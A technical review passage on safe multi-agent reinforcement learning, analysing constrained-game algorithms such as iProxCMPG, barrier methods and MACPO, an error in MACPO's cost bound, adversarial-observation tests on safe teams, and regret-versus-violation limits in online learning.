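Within a round, the violations can be large. With the step sizes from the proof, the first inner step moves both drivers from p = q = 0.6 to p = q = 1, where every encounter incurs the cost. The tolerance δₖ starts so high that even this policy passes the check for dozens of steps. Drivers who learn from real encounters would have to play these policies to collect their samples. The method therefore offers equilibrium safety on average, but doesn't keep drivers safe while they learn.

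### Two simulations

Jordan and colleagues tested the algorithm with two, four and eight agents on two problems where they consider coordination unrealistic. In the first, each agent is a factory that chooses between clean and dirty production, which earn profits of 2 and 4 per step. If at least one factory chooses dirty production, the next state is polluted, and every factory pays a tax of 4 in that state. A factory therefore gains from dirty production when another is already polluting, but usually loses when all the others are clean.

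The constraint in this game sets a minimum on total production. Each clean choice has a cost of 1, and the expected total cost over ten steps may not exceed 12. At most 60% of choices can therefore be clean with two factories, and at most 15% with eight. In ten independent runs for each number of agents, the factories converged to a constrained equilibrium that approximately met the limit.

In the second problem, small electricity producers decide how many units to sell, from zero to four, while demand moves among five levels. Each producer's profit falls as the others supply more. Each unit sold counts as 1 toward a system-wide limit of 16 over ten steps, so eight producers can each sell only 0.2 units per step on average. The producers again converged and met the limit on average.

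These results are encouraging for the method but barely test the theorem. Every run of the pollution game starts in the clean state, so the mismatch coefficient is infinite. For two agents with two actions each and a discount factor of 0.9, the proof's formula gives w = 7,200, but the simulations use 5. They also set the tolerance δₖ to zero and keep the last inner policy instead of one picked at random. The inner step sizes had to shrink by a factor of about seven as the number of agents rose from two to eight. Even in this two-state problem, the simulation with eight factories took a million runs, from 20 rounds of 20 inner steps with 2,500 runs per step.

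### A barrier that keeps every round feasible

Jordan and Kamgarpour obtain safety during learning by adding a barrier to every agent's reward. Agent i follows the slope of

Rᵢ(π) + η Σⱼ log(dⱼ − Cⱼ(π)),

where η is a small positive weight. The logarithm falls toward minus infinity as the slack in any limit approaches zero. All agents add the same term, so the game still has a potential, namely Φ plus the barrier. As before, the agents' separate steps form one gradient step on this joint function.

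In the private-reward version of the two-driver game, the slope for driver one is

1 − ηq/(1/2 − pq).

The ratio of η to the slack acts as a weight on the cost, and it rises as the drivers approach the limit. With η = 0.01, the slope is 0.96 at p = q = 0.6, falls to 0.3 at 0.7, and reaches zero at 0.702. The weight there is 1.42, close to the common multiplier of 1.414 at the even split. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, this weight reaches the right level without repeated violations.

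#### How the step size protects the limit

A barrier alone does not prevent a violation, because a large step could jump over it. Let s be the smallest slack in any limit, m the number of agents, b the number of limits, and L a bound on how fast rewards and costs can change. The step size is the smaller of

s² / (2mL²(s + ηb))

and a second term that keeps steps short where the barrier curves sharply. Near a limit, the barrier can make an agent's slope as large as L(1 + ηb/s). Multiplying this by the step size shows that no agent moves further than s/(2mL). The m agents together then move at most s/(2L), which can raise a cost by at most s/2. At least half the slack remains after every round.

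Each driver's first step from p = q = 0.6 is about 0.016, compared with 0.233 for the best feasible reply. Together, the two drivers' steps raise the cost from 0.36 to 0.379. Near the limit, the step size falls to about 0.0004.

The steps could shrink to zero before the agents reach an equilibrium. To rule this out, Jordan and Kamgarpour assume that near any limit there is always a direction that creates slack at a guaranteed rate. The barrier then pushes the agents away from the limit early enough to keep the slack above a fixed multiple of η. With η = ε, at least one joint policy in the first O(1/ε³) rounds is an ε-approximate equilibrium. The comparable bound without constraints is O(1/ε²).

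The guaranteed slack is η times a factor that shrinks exponentially with b. Even with the most favourable values of the other constants, this factor is about 1/96 for one limit, 1/10,000 for two and 1/1,800,000 for three. The guaranteed step size shrinks with the square of this factor, so the bound on the number of rounds grows very quickly as limits are added.

#### Where the guarantee applies

If the first joint policy in this method is strictly feasible, every later one is feasible, so the method provides safety during learning as well as equilibrium safety. In one experiment, two players chose contributions to a joint task under a limit of 0.15 on the product of their choices. This limit has the same form as the drivers' limit. In the other experiment, five players routed traffic through a network with capacity limits on two links. In both, the players converged to an equilibrium without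 leaving the feasible set.

The convergence theorem covers only static potential games. Like the existence theorem in the same paper, it requires playerwise concavity, which Markov games generally lack. The 1/ε³ bound therefore does not show that the barrier method would be faster than iProxCMPG on the problems iProxCMPG was designed for.

The players must also know the exact slack and slopes of their rewards and costs. Two real drivers would see only a cost of 0 or 1 at each encounter. To measure an expected cost near 1/2 to within 0.01, they would need about 10,000 encounters with unchanged policies, and the slack at p = q = 0.702 is less than 0.01. Jordan and Kamgarpour name an extension to noisy measurements as a next step.

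### What the agents still have to share

Neither method uses messages during learning, but both require the agents to agree on a good deal beforehand. All agents must run the same algorithm, in the same rounds, with the same constants. In the barrier method, these constants include the number of agents, since each agent's share of the slack depends on it. The agents must also start from a feasible joint policy, and no agent can verify feasibility from its own policy alone.

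In iProxCMPG, all agents use the common cost to decide whether to pursue reward or reduce cost, so they switch at the same moment. If one of two drivers has a sensor that misses a few collisions, that driver may still be speeding up to gain reward while the other is slowing down to reduce cost, and their updates no longer form a single gradient step.

iProxCMPG also needs shared randomness, because the proof requires all agents to pick the same inner policy in step 4. Suppose the candidates are (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9), each with an expected cost of 0.27. If the drivers pick separately, they may end up at (0.9, 0.9), with a cost of 0.81. They can avoid this by agreeing on a random seed in advance. The protocol of Jordan and Kamgarpour rules out shared randomness, and their method does not need it.

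Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that requiring all agents to run the same algorithm "may be seen as implicit coordination between agents". They leave open how to design methods for agents that may not know others exist.

Several papers from 2026 relax some of these requirements, but those that handle shared limits still let agents communicate. *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Tatarenko, Latafat and Bemporad, 2026) replaces multipliers with a penalty on violations and proves that the final joint action converges to the equilibrium. This is more useful than a guarantee that holds only for some unknown round. In the distributed version, agents exchange estimates of everyone's actions with their neighbours, and the squared distance to the equilibrium falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps. The theorem requires convex constraints and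 strongly monotone games, which have exactly one variational equilibrium. The two-driver game meets neither condition.

*Distributed GNEP Algorithms without Multiplier Sharing and Applications to Multi-Robot Coordination* (Yin, 2026) removes the exchange of multipliers, but agents still use information from their neighbours. The proofs again cover strongly monotone games, this time with linear shared constraints. The agents' multipliers need not agree, so the method can reach equilibria other than the variational one, depending on the starting point. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026), safety depends directly on communication. The constraint violation vanishes as the agents exchange information over their network for more rounds, or as the network becomes better connected.

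Methods with less coordination exist for games without cost limits. Etesami studies players who each control their own state and see only that state and their own payoffs. They update after every step, with no common rounds. Their average regret, the reward they lose compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight, falls roughly in proportion to 1/√T over T steps. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* bounds Nash regret in congestion games, which is how much an agent could gain by deviating from the current joint policy. Apart from approximation errors, this bound falls in proportion to T^(−2/15), so halving it takes about 180 times as many steps.

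A shared limit would undermine the regret comparison in Etesami's analysis, because a fixed policy that is feasible in one round may become infeasible in the next if another player changes its policy.

### When one agent takes larger steps

The barrier method's proof allots each agent an equal share of half the slack, but an agent can use more than its share. Suppose both drivers are at 0.6. Driver one takes its prescribed step to 0.616, but driver two moves to its best feasible reply, 0.833, about fifteen times as far as prescribed. The cost rises to 0.513. Driver two's move alone would have met the limit exactly, so driver one's step pushes the cost over the limit even though driver one followed the algorithm. The logarithm is undefined for negative slack, and the method has no rule for returning to the feasible set.

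The unused half of the slack provides some tolerance. If one agent multiplies its step size by k and the others follow the rule, the total increase in cost is at most

s(m − 1 + k)/(2m),

which is less than the slack s as long as k is below m + 1. With two drivers, the limit therefore still holds in every round if one of them doubles its step size.

Doubling the step size increases a driver's reward, however. The barrier holds driver one back in proportion to q and driver two in proportion to p, so the slower driver always meets more resistance and any lead grows. If both start at 0.6 and driver two uses double steps, driver two gets ahead on the way to the limit. It then keeps speeding up while driver one slows down, until driver two always goes fast and driver one does so only 49% of the time. Driver two earns 1 instead of the 0.702 it would have earned with equal steps, and driver one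 earns 0.49.

The same happens with equal step sizes if one driver starts slightly faster, and the ideal steps of iProxCMPG also widen such a lead. The limit holds throughout, so driver one cannot tell from the common cost that driver two has changed its step size.

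## Why cooperative update proofs do not cover self-interested agents

A driver that takes larger steps than the barrier method allots can push the cost over the limit, even if the other driver follows the rule exactly. The best-known algorithm for teams of safe learners, Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO), depends on the same kind of restraint. Gu and colleagues introduced it in 2021 with a theorem that, at every iteration of learning, the team's reward does not fall and every agent's cost stays within its limit. The cost guarantee amounts to safety during learning, for games with many states and private constraints. Recent papers such as *Co2PO* (2026) still compare new methods with MACPO.

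### One reward and one update after another

All agents in MACPO's setting receive the same reward, and each has its own cost limits. The proof relies on the advantage of a joint action a in state s,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the team plays a once and then returns to its current policy, and V(s) is the expected total reward if it follows that policy throughout. With the agents in any order 1, …, n, the advantage splits into one term per agent:

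A(s, a) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₁, a₂) + … + Aₙ(s, a₁, …, aₙ).

The term for agent h is the extra reward expected from its action, given the actions of the agents before it and averaged over the possible actions of the agents after it. Each term is the difference between two successive averages, so the intermediate averages cancel in the sum. The identity holds for any reward function.

In the common-reward version of the two-driver game, suppose both drivers go fast half the time, so the expected reward is 2.75. If driver one goes fast, the expected reward rises to 3, so A₁ is 0.25. If driver two then also goes fast, the reward is 4, so A₂ is 1. If driver two didn't know driver one's choice, it would estimate the advantage of going fast as only 0.25.

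This is why the agents update in sequence. Ignoring the cost limit, suppose p is 0.2 and q is 0.8, which gives an expected reward of 2.48. Each driver does better by matching what the other usually does, so driver one prefers to go fast and driver two prefers to go slow. If both switch at once, they end up at (1, 0) and the reward falls to 2. If driver one switches first, the reward rises to 3.6. Driver two, knowing this, then prefers to go fast as well, which raises the reward to 4.

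Agents that learn by turns, as in CA-CMPG, change one policy per round and need fresh data after each change. In MACPO, every agent updates each round, in random order, using one batch of data from the old joint policy. Each agent reweights the batch by how much more or less likely the recorded actions have become under the new policies of the agents that updated before it.

Reweighting accounts for the new actions but not for the new states to which they lead. Trust-region methods, on which MACPO builds, bound the resulting error by the size of the policy change. Write KLₕ for the largest KL divergence, over all states, between agent h's old and new policies. When the joint policy changes from π to π′,

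R(π′) ≥ R(π) + E[A(s, a)] − ν(KL₁ + … + KLₙ), with ν = 4γ max|A(s, a)| / (1 − γ)².

The expectation sums discounted advantages over states visited under the old policy and actions chosen by the new one. At a discount factor of 0.9, ν is 360 times the largest advantage, so the penalty outweighs the gain unless the policy changes are small.

Each agent picks the policy that maximises its own term of the sum minus its own penalty. An agent that keeps its old policy contributes zero, so its best choice contributes at least zero. The contributions therefore add up to at least zero, and the team's reward cannot fall.

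The argument works only if all the contributions go into the same sum. If agent 2 had its own reward, its update would improve that reward but could reduce agent 1's by any amount.

### How each agent protects the others' slack

For the costs, Gu and colleagues use a similar bound. With one cost per agent for simplicity, let Cᵢ(π) be agent i's expected cost and dᵢ its limit. Their lemma is

Cᵢ(π′) ≤ Cᵢ(π) + E[Bᵢ(s, aᵢ)] + νᵢ(KL₁ + … + KLₙ), with νᵢ = 4γ max|Bᵢ(s, aᵢ)| / (1 − γ)².

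Bᵢ(s, aᵢ) is the advantage of agent i's action, measured in agent i's cost and averaged over the other agents' old policies. The middle term predicts how agent i's update changes its cost, and the last term is supposed to account for the other agents' updates. The lemma contains an error, examined below, but it shows how the proof divides responsibility for safety.

An agent h that is about to update obeys two rules. Under the first, its own predicted cost must stay within its own limit, with a reserve for the steps that earlier agents have already taken. The second rule protects the other agents. For every agent l that has yet to update, agent h must satisfy

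KLₕ ≤ [dₗ − Cₗ(π) − νₗ × (sum of the KL steps already taken this round)] / νₗ.

If agent l has already updated, the numerator also subtracts the predicted change in cost from its own update. The smallest of these bounds is agent h's radius, the furthest its policy may move. Suppose agent l has a slack of 0.1, its largest cost advantage is 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.9. Then νₗ is 180 and the radius is about 0.00056. An agent that takes some action 10% of the time could raise that to about 11%. If the first agent moves the full radius, the others cannot change their policies until agent l has lowered its own cost.

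The guarantee depends on the other agents at every step of the proof.

| Step in the proof | What the other agents must do |
|---|---|
| The contributions add up to a gain in reward | Maximise the same reward and subtract the KL penalty |
| Later agents reweight the data by earlier agents' new policies | Report their new policies truthfully, then play them |
| The sum of KL steps in the cost bound is small | Limit their own steps |
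| The radius keeps each step within everyone's slack | Use the others' costs and limits, and put them before their own reward |
| The next round starts from a feasible joint policy | Have complied in every earlier round |

The corrected cost bound holds for any change of policy, whatever the agents' motives. But it guarantees safety only if all its terms are small, and agent i controls only one of the KL steps.

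A self-interested agent has little reason to help satisfy other agents' limits. Under private constraints, even a constrained Nash equilibrium requires an agent to respect only its own limits. MACPO's second rule, however, requires an agent to give up reward to satisfy limits that are not part of its own problem.

### A cost that agent 1 cannot prevent

A game with two states, safe and hazardous, shows how much depends on this rule. In either state, agent 2 pushes with probability x. A push makes the next state hazardous, and otherwise the next state is safe. Agent 1 pays 1 at every step in the hazardous state, whatever it does. With a safe start and a discount factor of 0.9, agent 1's expected cost is

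x(0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 9x.

If agent 1's limit is 1, x can be at most 1/9. The game fits MACPO's formal setting because agent 1's immediate cost depends only on the state, and agent 2 affects that cost only through the next state.

Now suppose agent 2 earns 1 for each push and has no cost limit of its own. It moves to x = 1, and agent 1's cost is 9. Agent 1's policy does not appear in the formula 9x, so no algorithm for agent 1 can reduce this cost. Under private limits, the game has no constrained Nash equilibrium, because agent 2 can gain by pushing more often at any feasible x and has no limit to stop it. If agent 2 had to respect agent 1's limit too, x = 1/9 would be an equilibrium.

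Small steps delay the violation but do not prevent it. Agent 2 might keep MACPO's KL penalty to stabilize its own learning but ignore the rule that protects agent 1. If it starts from x = 0.1, where agent 1's cost is 0.9, each update at first multiplies x by about 1.03. The cost passes the limit on the fourth update. After about 115 updates, agent 2 pushes nine times out of ten and agent 1's cost is 8.1.

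### An error in the cost bound

A cooperative agent 2 that followed MACPO should stop at x = 1/9. The lemma as printed is false in this game, so applying it does not make the agent stop there. Gu and colleagues do not work through such an example.

Agent 1's actions affect neither its current cost nor the next state, so the advantage B₁(s, a₁) is zero for every action in both states, and ν₁ is also zero. The lemma then reduces to C₁(π′) ≤ C₁(π), which would imply that agent 1's cost cannot rise whatever agent 2 does. But increasing x from 0.1 to 0.2 raises that cost from 0.9 to 1.8.

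The proof starts from a trust-region theorem for a single agent and treats the team as one agent that chooses joint actions. That theorem requires the advantage of the joint action, Bᵢ(s, a), but the appendix uses the advantage of agent i's own action, Bᵢ(s, aᵢ). Agent i's immediate cost depends only on its own action, but an advantage also includes future costs, which depend on the next state, and all the agents influence that state. The proof for the reward keeps the joint action, so this substitution does not affect the claim that the team's reward does not fall.

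The corrected bound is

Cᵢ(π′) ≤ Cᵢ(π) + E[Bᵢ(s, a)] + 4γ max|Bᵢ(s, a)| / (1 − γ)² × (KL₁ + … + KLₙ).

In the push game, the joint-action advantage is 0.9(1 − x) if agent 2 pushes and −0.9x if it does not. When x changes to x′, the middle term is 9(x′ − x), which equals the change in cost.

Correcting only the constant in front of the KL term would not be enough, because for small policy changes the KL divergence shrinks with the square of the change, while the cost rises in proportion to it. For example, going from x = 0.1 to 0.101 raises the cost by 0.009, but the KL term is only 0.0016 even with the corrected constant.

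The error also invalidates MACPO's safety theorem as printed. The radius for agent 2 divides agent 1's slack by ν₁, which is zero here, so the rule sets no limit on agent 2's step. One can avoid dividing by zero by giving agent 1 a second action that costs an extra 0.001 and that it never takes. Then ν₁ is 0.36, and at x = 0.1 the radius is about 0.28, which is wide enough for agent 2 to jump to x = 0.44, where agent 1's cost is almost 4. If the whole team earns 1 for each push, the KL penalty on the reward keeps the steps much smaller, but x still passes 1/9 on the fourth update, which breaks agent 1's limit even though every agent has followed the algorithm.

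For a team, the repair is fairly simple. The advantage decomposition applies to costs as well as rewards, so E[Bᵢ(s, a)] also splits into one term per agent. Each agent could keep the running total of these terms and the KL penalties within every agent's slack. An agent that keeps its old policy adds nothing to any total, so a permitted choice always exists, and the safety theorem would hold again. From x = 0.1, agent 2 could then move to about 0.106 in one update, for a cost of 0.95. However, each agent would have to estimate how its actions affect every other agent's costs, which the printed algorithm does not require.

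Zhao, Yang and colleagues later repeated the step in *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, which develops MAFOCOPS, a simpler relative of MACPO. They justify it by saying that the other agents' actions do not change the quantity inside the expectation. This is true of the own-action advantage but not of the joint-action advantage that the theorem requires. They also derive a bound on the worst violation after an update, but in the push game this bound would wrongly rule out any violation.

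Zhao and colleagues say that, apart from the order of the policies in the KL term, their cost bound is the same as the one in *Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-robot control* (Gu, Grudzien Kuba and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the MACPO work. The journal version therefore probably contains the same error.

Some newer methods do account for how one agent's actions affect a shared cost. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) describes an algorithm called IsCPO, in which each agent passes information from its update to the next, so that later agents can allow for the effect of earlier updates on a shared limit. The paper's own method divides a shared cost among the agents according to their influence. It measures the worst violation in an episode and uses a differentiable model of the environment to calculate how sensitive that violation is to each agent's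 actions. Each increase in cost is then assigned mostly to the agents with the greatest influence at that moment.

Zheng and colleagues give the example of three robots carrying a large payload towards an obstacle. If all three receive equal blame for a collision, their corrections conflict and they get stuck, even though one robot pushing in a different direction would be enough. In a version of the push game where pushes vary in strength, the same calculation would assign the whole cost to agent 2. This helps a team because agent 2 learns what to change, but a self-interested agent 2 could ignore the assigned cost, just as it could ignore a Lagrangian penalty.

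The error in the lemma is separate from the question of self-interest. Gu and colleagues claim their theorem only for fully cooperative teams. The push game is a counterexample even for those teams, and the corrected bound makes the theorem hold for them, but neither version of the theorem covers an agent that ignores the other agents' limits.

### From the theorem to simulated robots

The practical version of MACPO uses neural network policies, for which the maximum KL divergence over all states is too hard to compute, so it keeps the average KL divergence within a fixed threshold instead. Each agent linearly approximates its reward and costs around the current policy, then looks for the best policy change within its own cost limits. If the result breaks a limit, the agent takes a recovery step that only lowers its cost.

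This version drops the rule that limits an agent's step according to the others' slack, and its steps are much larger than the theory allows. The experiments with simulated walking robots use a KL threshold of 0.0065 and a discount factor of 0.99, at which νᵢ is 39,600 times the largest cost advantage. If the largest cost advantage were 1, the original rule would require a slack of about 257 for such a step, but the cost limits in the main walking tasks are between 0.2 and 5. Success in these experiments therefore supports the practical algorithm but not the theorem.

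Gu and colleagues also propose MAPPO-Lagrangian, which is easier to implement. Each agent has multipliers for its own costs and subtracts its cost advantages, weighted by these multipliers, from the common reward advantage. The method clips the learning objective instead of enforcing a KL threshold, so that an agent gains nothing from moving its action probabilities too far. In the push game, agent 1's multiplier would keep rising as long as the limit was broken, but this would have no effect because agent 1's cost advantage is zero. Agent 2 would have no multiplier because it has no cost of its own.

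#### What the experiments measured

Gu and colleagues built two sets of test problems. In Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, several agents control different body parts of one simulated robot. An ant-like robot, for example, incurs a cost of 1 at each step when it topples over or its torso comes within 1.8 metres of a wall. A cheetah-like robot incurs the same cost when it comes within 9 metres of a moving bomb. In Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, the agents share control of robot arms that must lift or stack objects or fit a peg into a hole without entering prohibited areas.

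In runs with five random seeds, the constrained methods MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both brought costs down to their limits soon after training began, even from unsafe starting policies. IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO, which ignore costs, largely violated the limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian usually earned more reward than MACPO but was slower to settle within the limits at first. Neither earned more reward than HAPPO, so meeting the limits meant giving up some reward.

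All of these tasks are cooperative, and their costs suit the method better than those in the push game. They depend on the position of a robot or tool that the agents move together, so an agent that pushes the robot's torso towards a wall also raises its own cost. The own-action advantage then captures much of the harm that the agent does to its teammates. In the practical version of MACPO, however, each agent compares its own predicted cost increase with the full slack from the start of the round, so several agents can use up the same slack, as the two drivers did when they sped up together.

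Other tests of these methods are less favourable. Zhao and colleagues report that MACPO's updates often become infeasible, so it needs recovery steps that can waste samples. In their walking tasks, also with five seeds, MAPPO-Lagrangian performed much like the unconstrained MAPPO except with the cheetah-like robot, where the limit was far below the cost of unconstrained learners. Both MACPO and their own MAFOCOPS performed worse as they divided the robot among more agents.

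Average cost curves also do not show how often single episodes exceed the limit. *Co2PO* adds the highest average cost at any training checkpoint and the share of test episodes whose cost exceeds the limit. These come closer to measuring safety during learning, but they cover only the checkpoints, not every policy the agents play between them.

### Tests with compromised teammates

Experiments have begun to examine what happens when some members of a trained team stop behaving as intended. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested the safe team learners MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian, WCMASAC and HASAC-Lag. After training a team and fixing its policies, they slightly altered the observations of a few randomly chosen agents, using knowledge of the policies to choose alterations that would lead to costly actions. The other agents saw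 the true state and could respond to their teammates' odd behaviour.

In one task, six agents control simulated robot hands that turn objects. The table shows the average cost per episode under the attack variant that directly targets the safety cost.

| Algorithm | No agents compromised | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 106.5 | 126.4 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 |
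| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 35.3 | 43.1 | 46.8 |

In all of these cases, the team's average reward was at least as high as without the attack, so someone monitoring only task performance would not have noticed it. Zhu and colleagues suggest watching for episodes where the reward looks normal but the observed cost is higher than the agents' own models predict.

The figures vary a good deal between episodes. MACPO's cost with three compromised agents, for example, has a standard deviation of 41.5. The design of the attack also explains less of MACPO's increase in cost than the table suggests. Random noise in three agents' observations raised its cost to 128.8, nearly as much as the targeted attack did, though the noise also lowered the reward. MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost stayed at zero under random noise and rose only under the targeted attack.

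#### How the damage grows with the number of agents

Zhu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the extra cost. If m agents are compromised and no observation changes by more than ε, the cost increase from attacking a single step is at most

2m²εLc(u + γ/(1 − γ)).

L measures how strongly the policies react to a change in observation, c limits how much one agent can affect the cost, and u is the highest probability, under any joint action, of moving from the current state to an unsafe one. The bound grows linearly with the size of the alterations and quadratically with the number of compromised agents. Over a whole episode, the bound has a further term proportional to m³ε², because the altered actions also change which states the team visits.

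Several compromised agents can together do more harm than the sum of the harms each would do alone, as when two drivers speed up at once.

The quadratic bound is an upper limit, and actual costs can grow much more slowly. Going from one compromised agent to three multiplies the one-step bound by nine, but in the hand task, the increase in cost over the undisturbed team grew only by a factor of 1.6 for MACPO and 3.2 for WCMASAC, with the other two algorithms in between. The bound also depends on the constants L and c, and it can be too large to be informative if the policies react sharply to small changes in observation.

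#### Why a misled teammate is not a self-interested learner

A compromised agent in these tests still follows the policy it learned for the team. It acts badly because its observations are slightly wrong, and it can take only the actions its policy would choose given such small errors. It does not learn from the outcome or change its policy in response to the other agents.

A self-interested learner has none of these restrictions. It can take any available action and keep adjusting until it finds what earns it the most reward. But unlike the attacker in these tests, it does not aim to raise the cost. The measured increases are therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the increases self-interested learners would cause. They show that a policy trained to be safe with particular teammates can become unsafe when some of those teammates change their behaviour only slightly.

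None of the experiments by Gu, Zhao, Zheng or Zhu and their colleagues pairs a constrained learner with one that pursues only its own reward. *Co2PO* and *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* are also about agents that coordinate or cooperate. Theorists have studied the competitive case for much longer. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe MARL* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) traces constrained Markov games with competing agents to work by Altman and Shwartz in 2000.

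The existing benchmarks could support such an experiment. One could train a team to walk within its cost limit, then let the agent that controls one leg continue learning for speed alone while the others keep adapting under the constraint. The cost curves would show how much of the violation the other agents can undo. In the push game they can undo none of it, but on a robot whose other legs can steer it away from the wall, they could undo a large part.

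## What cannot be guaranteed against an agent that adapts freely

Online learning addresses the general question of how much of a self-interested agent's harm the others can undo. It is a theory of repeated decisions that makes no assumptions about the other agents. Those agents may hold their policies fixed, learn for themselves or act out of spite, and they may react to everything the learner has done. In many games, the learner can still keep its average cost within the limit. In some of those games, however, it cannot do so and also earn nearly as much reward as the best policy that meets the limit.

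### Regret and violation

Let xₜ be the learner's policy in round t. For any policy x, let rₜ(x) be the reward it would earn in round t and gₜ(x) be its cost in that round minus the limit, so a negative gₜ(x) means the cost is below the limit. If driver two goes fast with probability qₜ, then gₜ(p) = pqₜ − 1/2 for driver one. Both rₜ and gₜ change from round to round because the other agents' policies do.

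Regret is the reward that the learner missed by not playing the best fixed policy in hindsight:

Regret(T) = max over x in B of Σₜ rₜ(x) − Σₜ rₜ(xₜ).

The set B contains the policies that count as fair comparisons. Cumulative constraint violation is

V(T) = max(0, Σₜ gₜ(xₜ)).

Either quantity is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so that its average per round goes to zero. If V(T) is sublinear, the average cost meets the limit in the long run.

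In V(T), slack in one round can cancel an excess in another. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) contrasts it with hard violation, V₊(T) = Σₜ max(0, gₜ(xₜ)), where nothing cancels. For the drivers who alternated between both going fast and both going slow, V(T) stays bounded but V₊(T) grows like T/4. Safety during learning requires V₊(T) = 0. The impossibility result below holds even for V(T), the less strict measure.

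The choice of B matters just as much. B may contain every policy that meets the limit on average over the T rounds, or only those that meet it in every round. Suppose driver two goes fast in half of the rounds and slow in the rest. If driver one always goes fast, its average cost is exactly 1/2, so this policy belongs to the larger set. The smaller set contains only policies with p ≤ 1/2.

In both cases, the comparison policy is evaluated on the rounds as they happened. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) notes that this ignores how an adapting opponent would have responded if the learner had played that policy.

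### An opponent that no learner can handle

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved that in some games no learner can keep both regret and violation sublinear against every opponent, if B contains all policies that meet the limit on average. Anderson, Iosifidis and Leith (2022), in *Lazy Lagrangians with Predictions for Online Learning*, give a short version of the proof. The learner picks a number x between 0 and 1, and the opponent chooses between two kinds of round:

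| Round | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2x | 2x − 1 |
| Lenient | x | −1 |

In a strict round, any x above 1/2 exceeds the limit. A lenient round provides a slack of 1 whatever the learner does. If half the rounds are lenient, the learner can play x = 1 in every round and still meet the limit on average. But it must choose x in the strict rounds without knowing whether lenient rounds will follow.

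The opponent repeats two steps:

1. Play strict rounds until the learner's average choice since the start of the game falls below 3/4.
2. Play lenient rounds for as long as the strict block lasted.

Either the strict blocks always end, or one of them goes on forever.

Suppose they always end, and let t be the total number of rounds played by the end of a lenient block. Half of these rounds were lenient, so x = 1 meets the limit on average and is the best policy in hindsight. Compared with it, the learner loses 1 − x in each lenient round and twice that in each strict one. When the last strict block ended, after s rounds, the learner's average x was below 3/4, so it had lost more than s/4. The next lenient block was no longer than s, so s is at least t/2. The regret is therefore at least t/8 at the end of every lenient block.

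Now suppose that a strict block starts after s rounds and never ends. The learner's average then stays at or above 3/4. The first s rounds contributed at most s of slack. The learner's choices in the later rounds add up to at least 3T/4 − s, so those rounds exceed the limit by at least

2(3T/4 − s) − (T − s) = T/2 − s.

The total violation is at least T/2 − 2s, which is at least T/8 when T ≥ 16s/3. The printed proof has slightly different constants at this step because of small errors that do not affect the result.

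Two simple learners illustrate the two cases. The first always plays x = 1/2 against an opponent that alternates between strict and lenient rounds. It earns 1.5 per pair of rounds, whereas x = 1 would have earned 3, so its regret over T rounds is 3T/4. It also leaves half a unit of slack unused per round. The second learner always plays x = 1, faces only strict rounds, and exceeds the limit by 1 in each.

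The opponent decides using only the learner's past choices, so Anderson and colleagues point out that the result holds even if the learner sees each round's reward and cost functions before choosing. Reacting faster or perfectly forecasting the opponent's next move would not help, because the learner needs to know how much slack it will receive later.

In the proof, the cautious learner's regret is high because x = 1 would have done so well in the rounds that took place. But if the learner had played x = 1, the opponent would have kept the rounds strict and the learner would have broken the limit every time. High regret against an adapting opponent therefore does not always mean the learner made an avoidable mistake.

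### The same conflict between two drivers

In both the game that Mannor and colleagues used and the two-driver game, the learner's frequency of one action times the opponent's frequency of another may not exceed 1/2. Their proof also applies to the private-reward version of the two-driver game, in which driver one earns 1 for going fast and 0 for going slow.

Driver two goes fast until driver one has gone fast in at most 3/4 of the encounters in that phase, then goes slow for equally long, and repeats. If driver one meets the limit in the long run, it must slow down whenever driver two keeps going fast, so driver two switches infinitely often. At the end of each slow phase, driver two has gone fast in exactly half of all encounters. Always going fast would have earned driver one an average reward of 1 at an average cost of 1/2. Driver one has gone fast in at most 7/8 of all encounters, so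 its average reward is at least 1/8 lower.

For games with a single constraint, the paper also identifies the most a learner can guarantee. Let q be the share of encounters in which driver two goes fast. The best fixed policy in hindsight earns 1 if q is at most 1/2, and 1/(2q) otherwise. The highest reward driver one can guarantee is the largest convex function of q that never exceeds the reward of that policy, which is 1 − q/2.

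| Share of encounters with driver two fast | Best fixed policy in hindsight | Highest guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Driver one can reach the right-hand column and meet the long-run limit with probability 1, whatever driver two does. Driver one's strategy relies on calibrated forecasts of driver two's behaviour, whose stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Driver one gives up the most reward when driver two is fast half the time, because driver one then cannot tell whether a spell of fast driving is temporary or permanent.

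This guarantee requires the learner to have a feasible reply to every mixture of the opponent's actions. Driver one meets this condition because it can always go slow. The condition fails in the push game, where agent 1 cannot influence its own cost, and agent 2 can break the limit forever.

### Low regret is harder still in Markov games

The games discussed so far have a single state. In games with several states, a learner may be unable to keep its regret low even without a cost limit.

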